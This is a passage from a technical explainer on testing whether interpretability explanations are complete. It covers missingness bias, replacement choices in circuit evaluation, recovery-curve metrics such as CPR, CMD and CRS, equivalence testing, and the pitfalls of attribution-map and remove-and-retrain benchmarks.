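Unfamiliar inputs can also push predictions consistently in one direction. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) studies this distortion, known as missingness bias, in medical models. In one example, an image classifier correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but its prediction changed to "healthy" when the researchers blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. Across many scans, masking shifted predictions towards "healthy" even when the masks avoided the central areas most likely to contain a tumour.

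The effect on a completeness test depends on the class. For a scan with a tumour, the kept set scores too low, and the score rises as the tester restores irrelevant background. For a healthy scan, the score is already high before the tester restores anything, so it can't rise much. Averaging over both kinds of scan can hide both errors.

A standard measure of the bias compares how often the model predicts each class on full and on reduced inputs. If pᶜ is the share of reduced inputs that the model assigns to class c, and qᶜ is the share of full inputs, the measure is their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common way to express how far one probability distribution is from another:

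$$\text{bias} = \sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

If the model labels half of the full scans "healthy" but 90% of the reduced ones, the bias is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It is 0 when the proportions match. The measure takes little computation, but it misses errors that cancel out, such as when equal numbers of scans change from "healthy" to "tumour" and from "tumour" to "healthy".

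Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias with a small layer, MCal, placed after the model. It multiplies the model's class scores by a matrix and adds a constant to each, which takes only six fitted numbers for two classes. They choose those numbers so that the corrected prediction for a reduced input matches the original model's prediction for the full input. Since the bias changes with the fraction of the input removed, they recommend a separate correction for each fraction. On brain scans, two common attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, produced better rankings with the corrected model, meaning that the top-ranked regions preserved more of the prediction. MCal was often competitive with retraining or redesigning the model, but all the tests used medical data.

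A completeness test should report the MCal-corrected curve alongside the uncorrected one, not in place of it. MCal adjusts only the final class scores, so it can correct a consistent bias towards "healthy" but can't recover evidence that those scores no longer contain. It is also trained to match the full-input prediction, which the kept set is supposed to reproduce by itself, so it may help an incomplete set match that prediction. If the tester uses a different correction at each removal rate, a jump in the curve may come from the switch between corrections. If a rise disappears after correction, bias may have caused the rise, or MCal may have removed it by helping the incomplete sets.

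### Replacements that change which set looks better

In 2024, Miller and colleagues listed six choices in designing tests of circuits, including the replacement value, and found that no two of seven earlier studies had made all six the same way. Small, reasonable-looking changes to these choices often led to very different scores. They concluded that a circuit's score reflects the researchers' choices as well as the circuit, because the replacement helps define the task the circuit has to perform.

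Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* whether the replacement can also give the worse of two circuits the better score. They suspected an effect they call context distortion, in which replaced signals change the inputs of the kept units, so those units no longer compute what they do in the intact model. In the opening example, setting g to zero has this effect on the later part that outputs max(0, s + g − 10).

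They started from reference circuits for four tasks that earlier studies had analysed, and for ten tasks in small models built with a known mechanism. To make alternatives of the same size, they swapped between one unit and 75% of the reference circuit for units outside it (connections in most tasks, whole heads in one). They then measured each circuit in two ways:

- The validation score is the negative KL divergence between the circuit's output distribution and the whole model's. It uses 100 prompts, and the replacement can be resampling, an average or zero.
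- The held-out result is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the intact model on 100 other prompts, always with resampling.

A pair counts as misranked if the circuit with the better validation score has the worse held-out result. For one task, Greater-Than, the held-out result is instead the share of phrases such as "from 1732 to 17" that the model correctly completes with a later year.

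The table gives misranking rates for this task and the Mary-and-John task. Reference pairs compare the reference circuit with an alternative, and candidate pairs compare two alternatives.

| Task and pairs | Validation score | Resampling | Average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, candidate pairs | KL | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Greater-Than, candidate pairs | logit difference | 9.2% | 11.1% | 24.6% |
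| Mary-and-John, reference pairs | KL | 4.4% | 33.9% | 3.9% |
| Mary-and-John, reference pairs | logit difference | 2.2% | 5.0% | 78.9% |

The best replacement for the units left out depends on the task and on the score. When zeros replaced them on Greater-Than, the KL score ranked the worse of two candidate circuits higher more than half the time, and in those cases that circuit was on average 25.5 percentage points worse. On the Mary-and-John task, however, the KL score did best with zeros, slightly worse with resampling, and worst with averages. Scoring by logit difference reverses this again.

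The KL score also misranked circuits found by four automated discovery methods. With resampling on the four previously studied tasks, the worse circuit got the better KL score in 13.2% to 24.4% of candidate pairs, depending on the method.

To test their explanation, Geng and colleagues took 100 misranked pairs from these discovery results and restored some of the signals from the intact model without changing the circuits. In 96 of the pairs, some restoration made the score rank the better circuit higher on both the validation and the held-out prompts. The ranking flipped in 60 pairs when the search restored only about 5% of the eligible groups of connections.

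#### How much the results establish

The held-out test also replaces the units left out, always by resampling. The 53.4% for zeros therefore measures how often zeros and resampling disagree about which circuit is better. Treating resampling as correct is a choice, and a held-out test that used zeros might have counted the disagreements as errors by resampling instead.

Geng and colleagues have some evidence for their yardstick. The reference circuits in the ten constructed models agree with the intact model on at least 97% of answers, and the published Mary-and-John circuit agrees on 99%. Larger swaps generally lower agreement. The yardstick is less convincing on a fourth group of prompts, which ask for the next part of a Python docstring, because the published circuit agrees on only 34% of answers there.

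The yardstick can't explain the misrankings when both measurements use resampling, but most of those are small. Among the discovery results for the four studied tasks, the median loss was 0.67 percentage points, and only 36 of 959 misranked pairs lost 5 points or more. With 100 prompts and three donors for each, a loss of 0.67 points is two answers out of 300. Some of these cases are probably noise, and others may arise because a circuit can match the whole distribution well and still get a close decision wrong. The losses under zeros are harder to dismiss, because in the experiment with swapped units, 10,607 of the 16,234 misranked candidate pairs on the studied tasks lost at least 5 points.

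The figure of 96 out of 100 is less impressive than it looks because the search allowed up to 50 attempts for each pair. All 100 pairs were misrankings that had persisted on both sets of prompts. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of flipping the order, at least one of 50 would succeed about 92% of the time. The attempts weren't independent, and a success had to hold on new prompts, so chance alone is unlikely to account for the result. But Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls, and because they searched only misranked pairs, the experiment can't show how often the same restorations would spoil a correct ranking. They also acknowledge that restored signals may supply information the circuit couldn't compute by itself.

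The experiment therefore shows that replaced signals can determine which circuit scores higher, but not what share of all misrankings they cause. In an addition test, performance may rise because the restored unit carries part of the answer, or because it returns the kept units to conditions in which they work normally. Geng and colleagues leave open whether such supporting units belong in the circuit. A circuit could omit them if its purpose is to show where a model finds the answer, but it needs them if its purpose is to predict what happens when a part fails.

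### Running two replacements

Since no replacement is reliable for every model, a practical rule is to run the whole test with at least two that leave different information in place. For a model's internal parts, averages and resampling are a reasonable pair, with zeros as a third if resources allow. For images, one option is to use both a flat colour, which may look strange to the model, and imputation, which may put evidence back. The ranking, test inputs and tolerance should stay the same across runs. F(empty) must be measured again for each replacement, but F(M) only needs to be measured once.

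The pattern of disagreement gives a clue to its cause:

| After the cut-off, the curve rises with | A likely reason |
|---|---|
| every replacement | the kept set lacks units that the model uses |
| zeros but not averages | later units supply a steady level that the kept units need |
| resampling but not averages | donor values push towards another answer or vary too much |
| a flat colour but not imputation | the flat colour is strange, or imputation puts the evidence back |

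These are starting points for further checks, and a disagreement can also come from noise. For example, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections that ACDC had selected for only one group of words, such as rare ones, added them to the universal core, and checked whether accuracy rose more for that group than for the others. With resampling, the extra gain was about 0.02 to 0.03 and statistically significant in all five models. With averages it wasn't significant in any model, and with zeros it was at most 0.012. They concluded that resampling probably produced the small advantage.

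When the units left out were replaced with averages, the extra gain in the three largest models was about 0.05 to 0.07, which is larger than with resampling but too noisy to be significant. When they were replaced with zeros, accuracy in those models fell close to chance, so there was hardly any gain to compare. The sizes of the gains suggest that the test with averages was too imprecise to show whether the effect disappears, although counting significant results would suggest that it does.

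A report should therefore give the largest change under each replacement, its uncertainty, and the rank at which it occurs. For the opening example, this means reporting that the explanation is complete when averages replace the missing units but incomplete when zeros do, with the change occurring when the second unit, g, is added.

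## Reading the recovery curve

An addition test produces a curve of the recovered share against the number of units kept. Since every curve starts at 0 and ends at 1, the evidence about an explanation lies in the path between. Five shapes are worth telling apart:

| Shape | Example of successive shares | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Early rise, then flat at 1 | 0, 0.8, 1, 1, 1, 1 | the kept set is enough by itself and may be complete |
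| Early rise, then flat below 1 | 0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 1 | the kept set lacks units that rank much lower |
| Slow climb | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | many units contribute a little each, or the ranking is poor |
| Late jump | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | a unit that others depend on ranks too low, or a group works only jointly |
| Rise above 1, then fall | 0, 0.7, 1.2, 1.4, 1.3, 1 | the kept set lacks units that lower performance |

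The recovery curve can climb slowly even when the ranking is perfect. In their work on text classifiers, Edin and colleagues compare two additive toy models, one with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other with weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. If the tester adds the inputs in descending order of weight and sets the rest to zero, the first model's curve runs 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1 and the second's runs 0.7, 0.9, 1, 1. The averages are 0.75 and 0.90, although both rankings are correct.

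To separate the ranking's effect on the score from the model's, Edin and colleagues rescale the score by the best and worst values that any order could give for that model and input. Both toy models then score 1. Trying every order was practical only for texts of up to about 12 words, so for longer texts they used a beam search, which extends a small number of the best partial orders one word at a time. The rescaling changed which models scored best but largely preserved the ranking of attribution methods. If a curve climbs slowly but about as fast as the best order allows, the model spreads the behaviour over many units, and no short explanation of it will be complete.

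When performance jumps late in the curve, it is useful to test the unit restored at the jump by restoring it immediately after the cut-off instead. If performance jumps there too, the kept set lacked only that unit. If performance doesn't change, the unit has an effect only in combination with other units that the original order had already restored. In the six-unit toy model, D adds 3 when restored fifth but nothing when restored immediately after A, B and E, because C is still missing.

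The scale of the horizontal axis also affects how early a rise appears. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, so a jump at the 300th connection falls within the first 1% of a linear axis. On a logarithmic axis from 1 to 32,491, the same jump is more than halfway across.

### Overshoot and negative units

Overshoot means that the kept set outperforms the whole model. A completeness test has to count falls in performance as well as rises, because a test that counts only gains would treat overshoot as a success. In the six-unit toy model, an explanation that keeps every unit except N scores 9, and restoring N lowers the score to 8, the whole model's score. The explanation predicts the wrong output because it lacks N, so omitting N makes it as incomplete as omitting a unit that adds 1.

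A negative unit may support a different answer from the one the tester chose to score, so it isn't necessarily a fault in the model. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied ambiguous openings such as "After the politician signed the bill". The next word or mark could be a comma, if the bill is what the politician signed, or "was", if the bill is the subject of a new clause. Features that favoured each reading were active at the same time, so some working parts of the model will be negative whichever reading the score counts as positive.

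The units were features from sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's internal activity as many features, most of them inactive on any given input. The study kept the features whose estimated effect was above a threshold, in two language models and for two kinds of sentence. One kind resembles "The guitarist knew the song", which could end there or continue with "was".

| Model | Sentence type | Features kept | Recovered share |
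|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | "signed the bill" | 65 | 3.48 |
| Pythia-70m | "knew the song" | 155 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2b | "signed the bill" | 182 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2b | "knew the song" | 179 | 0.07 |

Hanna and Mueller also left all the features in the earliest layers working, and the counts of kept features don't include these. Even with this help, none of the four shares was near 1. They concluded that the circuit with a share of 3.48 had probably missed many important negative features. They had selected features by absolute size, which should have included strong negative features, so the missing ones may have been individually weak but numerous. When they lowered the threshold, the share approached 1 slowly and unevenly. Getting close took many hundreds of features in Pythia and thousands in Gemma, which they found too many to interpret by hand.

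The incomplete circuits still contained features that affected the model's answer. In Pythia, switching off the features that detect objects and turning up those that detect subjects and the ends of clauses reversed the model's usual preference for the comma. Changing the same number of random features did nothing. This is good evidence that the named features influence the answer, but it doesn't show how much of the mechanism they account for.

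### Summaries of the whole curve

Comparing many rankings by eye is impractical, so researchers usually reduce each curve to a number. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, MIB, introduced two such summaries for circuits. If f(k) is the recovered share when the circuit contains a fraction k of the model's connections, they are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

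CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. In practice, both are sums over a few measured circuit sizes.

For the toy model, it is enough to divide each score by 8, the whole model's score, and take a simple average over the six steps. The table gives the results for the two orders based on single-unit scores and for two new ones.

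| Order | Scores | Mean share (CPR) | Mean distance (CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, E, C, D, N (signed score) | 4, 4, 6, 6, 9, 8 | 0.771 | 0.271 |
| A, B, E, N, C, D (absolute size) | 4, 4, 6, 5, 5, 8 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| A, C, D, E, B, N | 4, 4, 7, 9, 9, 8 | 0.854 | 0.229 |
| A, C, D, E, N, B | 4, 4, 7, 9, 8, 8 | 0.833 | 0.208 |

The last two orders differ only in whether N is added before or after B, which has no effect by then. CPR is higher when N is added last, because the set stays above the model's own score for one more step. CMD is better when N is added as soon as the set's score exceeds the model's. CPR therefore suits finding units that strongly produce the behaviour, while CMD is closer to the aim of explaining everything the model does.

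In their paper on gradient-based circuit localization, Edin and colleagues object that CMD penalizes methods for correctly identifying strong negative units. Such methods give these units large absolute scores, so the units enter the circuit early, lower the recovered share and worsen CMD. This happens in the second row of the table, where N returns before C and D have added the points that it offsets. The objection is fair for small sets, but it doesn't make CPR a better measure of completeness, since CPR improves when negative units stay out.

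Published CPR values are often far above 1. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a public competition on MIB. On the Mary-and-John task in Gemma-2, one version of edge attribution patching had a CPR of 3.20, meaning that the share its circuits recovered was, on average, more than three times what would match the whole model. The same method had an almost perfect CMD of 0.04.

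No single curve can have both values. An average share of 3.20 is 2.20 away from 1, so the average distance from 1 must be at least 2.20. The two figures must come from different circuits, probably chosen by signed score for CPR and by absolute size for CMD. Readers of such a results table therefore can't assume that one explanation achieved both scores.

A method that learns its ranking by testing kept sets can also gain CPR through overshoot. Matryoshka Attribution learns this way, keeping a set of units and replacing the rest. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) compared Matryoshka Attribution's released circuits with those from their own method on MIB's twelve combinations of model and task. Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot, but its average CMD was about 0.92, against 0.24 for their method.

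#### Giving small sets more weight

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also wanted to change the linear scale that CPR and CMD use for circuit size. On that scale, the stretch from 1% to 2% of the units counts as much as the stretch from 50% to 51%, even though nearly every ranking has recovered the behaviour by then. Half of the area comes from circuits that contain more than half the model, which nobody would offer as an explanation.

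Their alternative, the circuit recognition score (CRS), averages over sizes on a logarithmic scale. For measured sizes ℓ₁ to ℓ_J, it is

$$\text{CRS} = \frac{\sum_j w_j \min\{1, f(\ell_j)\}}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Each weight w_j is the spacing between neighbouring values of log ℓ around that size. With sizes from 1 to 6, the first unit has a weight of 0.69 and the last 0.18. In the toy model, the signed order has a CRS of 0.654 with these weights, and the absolute order has a CRS of 0.605.

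Vaidyanathan and colleagues show how this can reverse a ranking, using two curves for subject–verb agreement in the model Qwen3-1.7B. One curve rises from the smallest circuits, while the other stays at zero until about 1% of the attention heads have been restored and then overshoots. The late curve scores better on CPR (1.01 to 0.94) and on CMD (0.05 to 0.06, where lower is better), but the early curve scores better on CRS (0.76 to 0.59).

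CRS is a good measure of how few units are enough, but a poor measure of completeness. It caps every share at 1, which hides overshoot. The last two orders in the toy table both have a CRS of 0.702, although they treat N differently. CRS also gives the least weight to the lowest-ranked units, which are the ones the completeness test checks. Even CMD combines the curve before and after the cut-off. To judge one explanation, the tester needs the largest change after that explanation's cut-off. The areas are useful for comparing rankings.

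#### Signed score or absolute size

Sorting by signed score tends to produce overshoot near the end of the curve, and sorting by absolute size produces dips, as in the toy model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested both orders with three attribution methods on fifteen combinations of model and task. For the method that measures each attention head's effect directly, the mean CRS for recovery was 0.59 with the signed order and 0.50 with the absolute order. The signed order also had the higher mean for both gradient methods, but for one of them its worst result was 0.07, compared with 0.24 for the absolute order. The signed order's higher means are partly due to how CRS is defined, because it penalizes an order for including negative units early but not for omitting them.

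Signed sorting also depends on getting the signs right. Nikankin and colleagues' competition entry discarded connections whose sign changed between samples. It then filled a fixed proportion of the circuit with the strongest positive connections and chose the rest by absolute size. Arad and colleagues suggest that this may make the circuit behave more like the whole model, and the entry did especially well on CMD. For a completeness test, it is safest to use the order the explanation gives and report any fall at the end of the curve as incompleteness.

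### What averages and scores can hide

The recovered share usually compares averages over many inputs, so a share of 1 shows only that the averages match. Suppose the whole model has a logit difference of 4 on each of two prompts, while the kept set has 6 on one and 2 on the other. If F(empty) is 0, the recovered share is 1, even though the kept set is off by 2 on both prompts. Adding a lower-ranked unit that corrects both errors would leave the curve flat. A second curve, plotting the average absolute change per prompt, would show the correction as a change of 2.

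The share also depends on whether averaging or dividing comes first. Suppose the full model's differences on two sentences are 4.0 and 0.1, and the kept set's are 4.0 and 0.6. Dividing the averages gives a share of 1.12, while dividing first gives shares of 1 and 6, which average 3.5. Hanna and Mueller divide first, and they had only 24 sentences of each type. A few sentences on which the full model scored barely above the baseline could therefore account for part of the 3.48, alongside the missing negative features.

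A curve can also be flat on one score but not on another. The table gives made-up next-word probabilities for two prompts where "Mary" is the right name. The last column gives the KL divergence between the kept set's predictions and the whole model's.

| | Mary | John | the | Mary ahead of John? | Logit difference | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, kept set | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | yes | 1.10 | 0.33 |
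| Prompt 1, whole model | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | yes | 1.10 | 0 |
| Prompt 2, kept set | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.979 | no | −0.10 | 0.0001 |
| Prompt 2, whole model | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.979 | yes | 0.10 | 0 |

On the first prompt, the missing units raise the probability of names in general. Restoring them doubles the probability of both names, so the accuracy and the logit difference stay the same. On the second prompt, restoring the units reverses the ranking of the two names, so accuracy goes from 0 to 1. The KL divergence hardly changes because both names have very low probabilities.

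The right score depends on what the explanation is meant to explain. The logit difference suits an explanation of how the model chooses between two names, and the KL divergence suits an explanation of its whole prediction. Accuracy is appropriate if only the final choice matters. A tester should name one main score before running the test and plot the others as a check. If the main curve is flat and another isn't, the tester should report that the explanation is complete only for the main score.

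### Testing the claim of no change

Finding no statistically significant change after the cut-off doesn't show that there is none, because the sample may be too small to detect one. With only ten prompts, almost any explanation would look complete by this standard.

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof by starting from the assumption that performance changes by more than the tolerance, and requires the data to rule that out. For each later point on the curve, take the score of the larger set minus the score of the kept set on every prompt. With n prompts, a mean difference of d̄ and a standard deviation of s, the 90% confidence interval is

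$$\bar d \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

where t is about 1.65 for large samples. If the whole interval lies between minus the tolerance and plus the tolerance, the tester can claim "no change larger than the tolerance" with at most a 5% risk of error. If the whole interval lies outside those limits, the explanation is incomplete. Anything else is inconclusive.

For example, with F(empty) at 0, a tolerance of 5% of GPT-2 small's logit difference on the Mary-and-John task is 0.178. Suppose the mean difference is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 1. With 100 prompts, the interval runs from −0.12 to 0.22. It includes 0, so the change would not be significant in an ordinary test, but it also includes changes larger than 0.178, so the result is inconclusive. With 1,000 prompts and the same mean and standard deviation, the interval runs from about 0 to 0.10, which is within the tolerance, so the claim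 of no change passes.

An explanation can be called complete only if every measured point after the cut-off passes. This test needs no correction for the number of points, because an explanation that really fails at one of them has at most a 5% chance of passing there, and so at most a 5% chance of passing overall. Claiming incompleteness requires more care, because each extra point raises the chance that noise alone will move an interval past the limit. A simple remedy is to measure the suspicious point again on fresh prompts.

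The tester should treat prompts as the units of the sample and average over donors first, because ten donor inputs for one prompt are not ten independent observations. If the tolerance applies to the recovered share instead of the raw score, the uncertainty in F(M) and F(empty) matters too. Bootstrapping accounts for it by resampling prompts with replacement, recalculating the whole share each time, and taking the middle 90% of the results.

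The mean change can be within the tolerance even when scores on individual prompts change a lot, so it helps to count the prompts whose score changes by more than a stated amount. If none of 100 prompts changes by that much, the true proportion that would is below about 3%, with 95% confidence.

Adding prompts after an inconclusive result until the test passes raises the risk of a false pass, because the tester looks at the data repeatedly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues added training runs where the first five hadn't separated two methods, and they warn that a clear difference found that way is weaker evidence than one from a fixed number of runs. The tester can avoid this problem by estimating the standard deviation from a small pilot sample, using it to choose the final number of prompts, and running the test once on new prompts.

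## Testing attribution maps on images and text

An attribution map gives a score to every pixel of an image or every word of a text. Testing the map for completeness requires a cut-off, a way to hide features from the model, and an assumption about what a change in accuracy means. *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) specifies all three for image classifiers, without changing the trained model. Other researchers retrain the model on reduced inputs or train a substitute for it, which solves some problems but creates others.

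### Soundness and completeness

Li and colleagues assign each feature i two non-negative values, φᵢ for the predictive information the model gets from the feature and ηᵢ for the score the attribution method gives it. The predictive set I contains every feature with φᵢ > 0, and the attributed set A contains every feature with ηᵢ > 0. A map is sound if every attributed feature is predictive, and complete if every predictive feature is attributed.

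Few real maps are perfectly sound or complete, so Li and colleagues also define both properties as ratios:

$$\text{soundness} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A \cap I} \eta_i}{\sum_{i \in A} \eta_i} \qquad\qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A \cap I} \varphi_i}{\sum_{i \in I} \varphi_i}$$

Suppose four pixels hold 4, 3, 2 and 1 units of predictive information. A map gives the first pixel a score of 6, the second 2, and a useless background pixel 2. Its soundness is 8/10, because 8 of the 10 points went to predictive pixels. Its completeness is 7/10, because the pixels it scored hold 7 of the 10 units of information.

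A map that gives every pixel a positive score is complete by this definition but useless to a reader, so the two ratios should be considered together. Neither ratio is closely related to the completeness axiom described earlier.

### Two algorithms

Nobody can observe φ directly, so Li and colleagues infer it from performance. They assume that if one set of features, P, gives lower performance than another, Q, then P holds less predictive information:

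$$F(P) < F(Q) \;\Rightarrow\; \sum_{i \in P} \varphi_i < \sum_{i \in Q} \varphi_i$$

The first algorithm adds features by rank:

1. Show the model the top 2% of pixels in every image and fill in the rest by imputation.
2. Add the next 1% and measure accuracy again.
3. If accuracy rises by less than 0.01, count the scores of the new pixels as false attribution.
4. Continue to a chosen level of accuracy, then divide the score that isn't false by the total score of all the pixels added.

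Suppose three batches with total scores of 5, 3 and 2 are added in turn, bringing accuracy to 0.40, 0.405 and 0.60. The second batch raises accuracy by only 0.005, so its score of 3 counts as false and the result is (5 + 2)/10, or 7/10.

This test measures soundness, although it looks like an addition test. A step that leaves performance unchanged counts against the pixels just added, and the algorithm never reaches the lower-ranked pixels, so a map that omits half of the predictive features can still score 1.

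The second algorithm measures completeness by removing every pixel whose score is at least t, imputing the missing values, and recording how far accuracy falls from its value on the full images. It repeats this for t from 0.9 down to 0.1. If the map gives high scores to all the predictive pixels, little information should remain after removal, so a larger fall means a more complete map. The size of the fall doesn't estimate the completeness ratio, because the assumption only lets us determine which of two sets holds more information.

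### Cutting by value instead of rank

The second algorithm cuts by attribution value because a ranking discards the size of the differences between scores. In an example from Li and colleagues, one method scores features x₁, x₂ and x₃ as 1, 2 and 3, while another scores them as 1, 1.1 and 100. Both give the same ranking, so a deletion test removes the features in the same order and produces the same curve. Yet x₃ is only slightly more important than x₂ in the first map, while it accounts for almost all of the attribution in the second.

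If we divide each map by its largest score, the first becomes 0.33, 0.67 and 1, and the second becomes 0.01, 0.011 and 1. A threshold of 0.5 now removes x₂ and x₃ from the first but only x₃ from the second. If the model relies on x₂, accuracy falls further for the first map, which shows that the second map's score for x₂ is too low.

The drawback is that the result depends on how the tester scales the scores. If the tester divides by the largest score, one extreme pixel can push all the others below every threshold. Li and colleagues clamp the scores to between 0 and 1 for some methods, including Integrated Gradients. Clamping the two example maps without rescaling them first would turn both into 1, 1, 1 and erase the difference they are meant to illustrate.

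The kept set should contain the units that the explanation shows to readers, such as the ten highest-scoring words. If readers see every pixel brighter than a fixed level, the kept set should contain those pixels, and its size will vary between images. The test that adds units after the cut-off requires only their ranking.

### When lower performance doesn't mean less information

Both algorithms rely on the assumption about performance, which a single negative feature can violate. In the six-unit toy model, adding N last lowers the score from 9 to 8. Under the assumption, the whole model would then contain less predictive information than the model without N. That is impossible if no feature can contain a negative amount of information, because adding a feature can't reduce the total.

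The assumption also fails when features affect the output only jointly. In the AND model, x₁ with x₂ gives 0.7 and x₃ with x₄ gives 0.3, so φ₁ + φ₂ must be greater than φ₃ + φ₄. But x₁ with x₃ gives 0, which is less than x₃ with x₄ gives, so φ₁ must be less than φ₄. Likewise, x₂ with x₄ gives 0, so φ₂ must be less than φ₃. Adding the last two inequalities gives φ₁ + φ₂ < φ₃ + φ₄, which contradicts the first, so no amounts of information can satisfy the assumption for this model.

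The completeness algorithm therefore ranks the maps incorrectly. A map of x₁ and x₂ includes both members of the more important pair but causes a fall of only 0.7, so it ranks below a map of x₁ and x₃, which causes the full fall of 1.0.

The soundness algorithm can wrongly penalize redundant features. In the OR model, the Shapley values of the four inputs are 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15. When the inputs are added in that order, x₁ raises the output to 0.7, x₂ adds nothing, and x₃ raises it to 1.0, where the algorithm stops. The algorithm counts the score of x₂ as false and reports a soundness of 0.50/0.85, or 0.59, although x₂ would raise the output as much as x₁ does if it were added first.

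The assumption doesn't support this step, because it covers only sets with different performance. The proof behind the soundness algorithm also relies on the premise that equal performance indicates equal information, and a second copy of a feature is a counterexample to that premise.

Li and colleagues add pixels in batches partly because a feature may contribute more alongside some features than others. Batches help when the features that work together have similar ranks. Li and colleagues conjecture that the assumption holds for fully trained models. We can't tell from toy models how often image classifiers violate it, but the overshoot in language-model circuits suggests that negative units, at least, are common.

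### The synthetic and ImageNet checks

Li and colleagues first tried their measures on a model whose workings they knew. Each of 1,000 data points consists of 200 random numbers, and the model adds them up and reports whether the sum is positive. Each number's correct attribution is its value, with the sign reversed when the answer is negative. They then randomly deleted attribution from these maps or added more.

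By the definitions, deleting attribution from a correct map should lower completeness and leave soundness at 1, while adding attribution to useless features should lower soundness. Li and colleagues report that both measures behave as expected. In one sentence of their discussion, however, they write that maps with deleted attribution score higher on completeness than correct maps. This contradicts their definitions and is almost certainly a mistake.

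Because the model only adds and the algorithms accept only positive scores, the map can get the best possible completeness score on this check while omitting nearly half of the numbers that the model adds up. The omitted numbers count against the answer, and Li and colleagues set their scores to zero. If we replace with zeros all the numbers that still have positive scores, only numbers that count toward the wrong answer remain, so accuracy falls to 0.

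The second check used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and the classifier VGG16, with maps edited to change the scores a lot but their order very little. The smallest distance between any two of the resulting curves averaged 0.50 for completeness and 0.18 for soundness, compared with about 0.02 for deletion and 0.01 for ROAD, a removal test that fills gaps by imputation.

The value-based measures therefore detect changes that the rank-based ones miss, but they don't necessarily score those changes correctly. One of the edits subtracts 0.6 from every score. If the scores run from 0 to 1, none is then above 0.4, so thresholds of 0.5 and higher remove nothing and accuracy can't fall, whatever the classifier does. Some of the difference in results between the original and edited maps therefore comes from the subtraction alone.

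Li and colleagues compared six attribution methods and found that none was best on both completeness and soundness. Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the smooth region with the most influence, did well on completeness, while Grad-CAM, which builds coarse maps from a network's late layers, did better on soundness. They also tried three ways of combining Integrated Gradients maps from noisy copies of an image. All three improved soundness, but only simple averaging improved completeness, so a cleaner heatmap doesn't necessarily cover more of what the model uses.

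### Retraining the model

Retraining is the main alternative to testing the original model on inputs unlike its training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) presents a method called remove and retrain (ROAR). The tester replaces the top-ranked pixels of every training and test image with an average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Good rankings should make accuracy fall quickly.

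Removing pixels at random shows most clearly why retraining is needed. When Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but networks trained on the reduced images reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed, and most of the original network's drop in accuracy came from the images being unlike those it was trained on.

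However, ROAR measures what a new model can learn from the remaining pixels, while a completeness test is meant to measure what the existing model uses. Suppose two watermarks each identify the class, and the original model has learned to read only one. An explanation that highlights this watermark is complete. But when that watermark is removed, the new model learns the other one and is just as accurate, so the explanation wrongly appears incomplete. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model isn't the one under study, and that accuracy may not drop until all the redundant information is removed.

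#### What a new network can learn from a mask

A new network can also learn from the pattern of missing pixels. Li and colleagues showed this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, by removing 70% of each image in two ways. One mask covered a central circle, and the other covered the centre and a small edge patch whose position depended on the class.

| Accuracy on the masked images | Central mask | Mask with a class-dependent patch |
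|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Retrained network | 0.60 or 0.66 | 0.88 |

The retrained network's accuracy with the central mask is 0.60 in the paper's bar chart but 0.66 in the caption. Either way, the class-dependent patch raised accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, although both masks removed the informative centre. In another experiment, Li and colleagues blacked out 5% of each training image, near the edge, in a position that again depended on the class. The retrained network scored 0.32 on unaltered photographs, compared with 0.89 for the original network, because it had learned to use the blacked-out patch instead of the object.

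Real attribution methods can produce such masks without being designed to. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) tested common methods on small logical tasks, where one can calculate how much information the visible inputs retain. Retrained models often did much better than that information alone would allow.

The shape of a mask affects retrained accuracy even when it has nothing to do with the class. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised for a 2026 workshop), Song, Cha and Seo randomly hid half of each image in a collection of bird photographs. Retrained accuracy was 71% when they hid scattered pixels and 28% when they hid one rectangle. They then blurred the maps from several attribution methods, which makes the masks more compact. Gaussian blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model.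 A better ROAR score alone therefore doesn't show that a map describes the model better.

#### Keeping the top features instead

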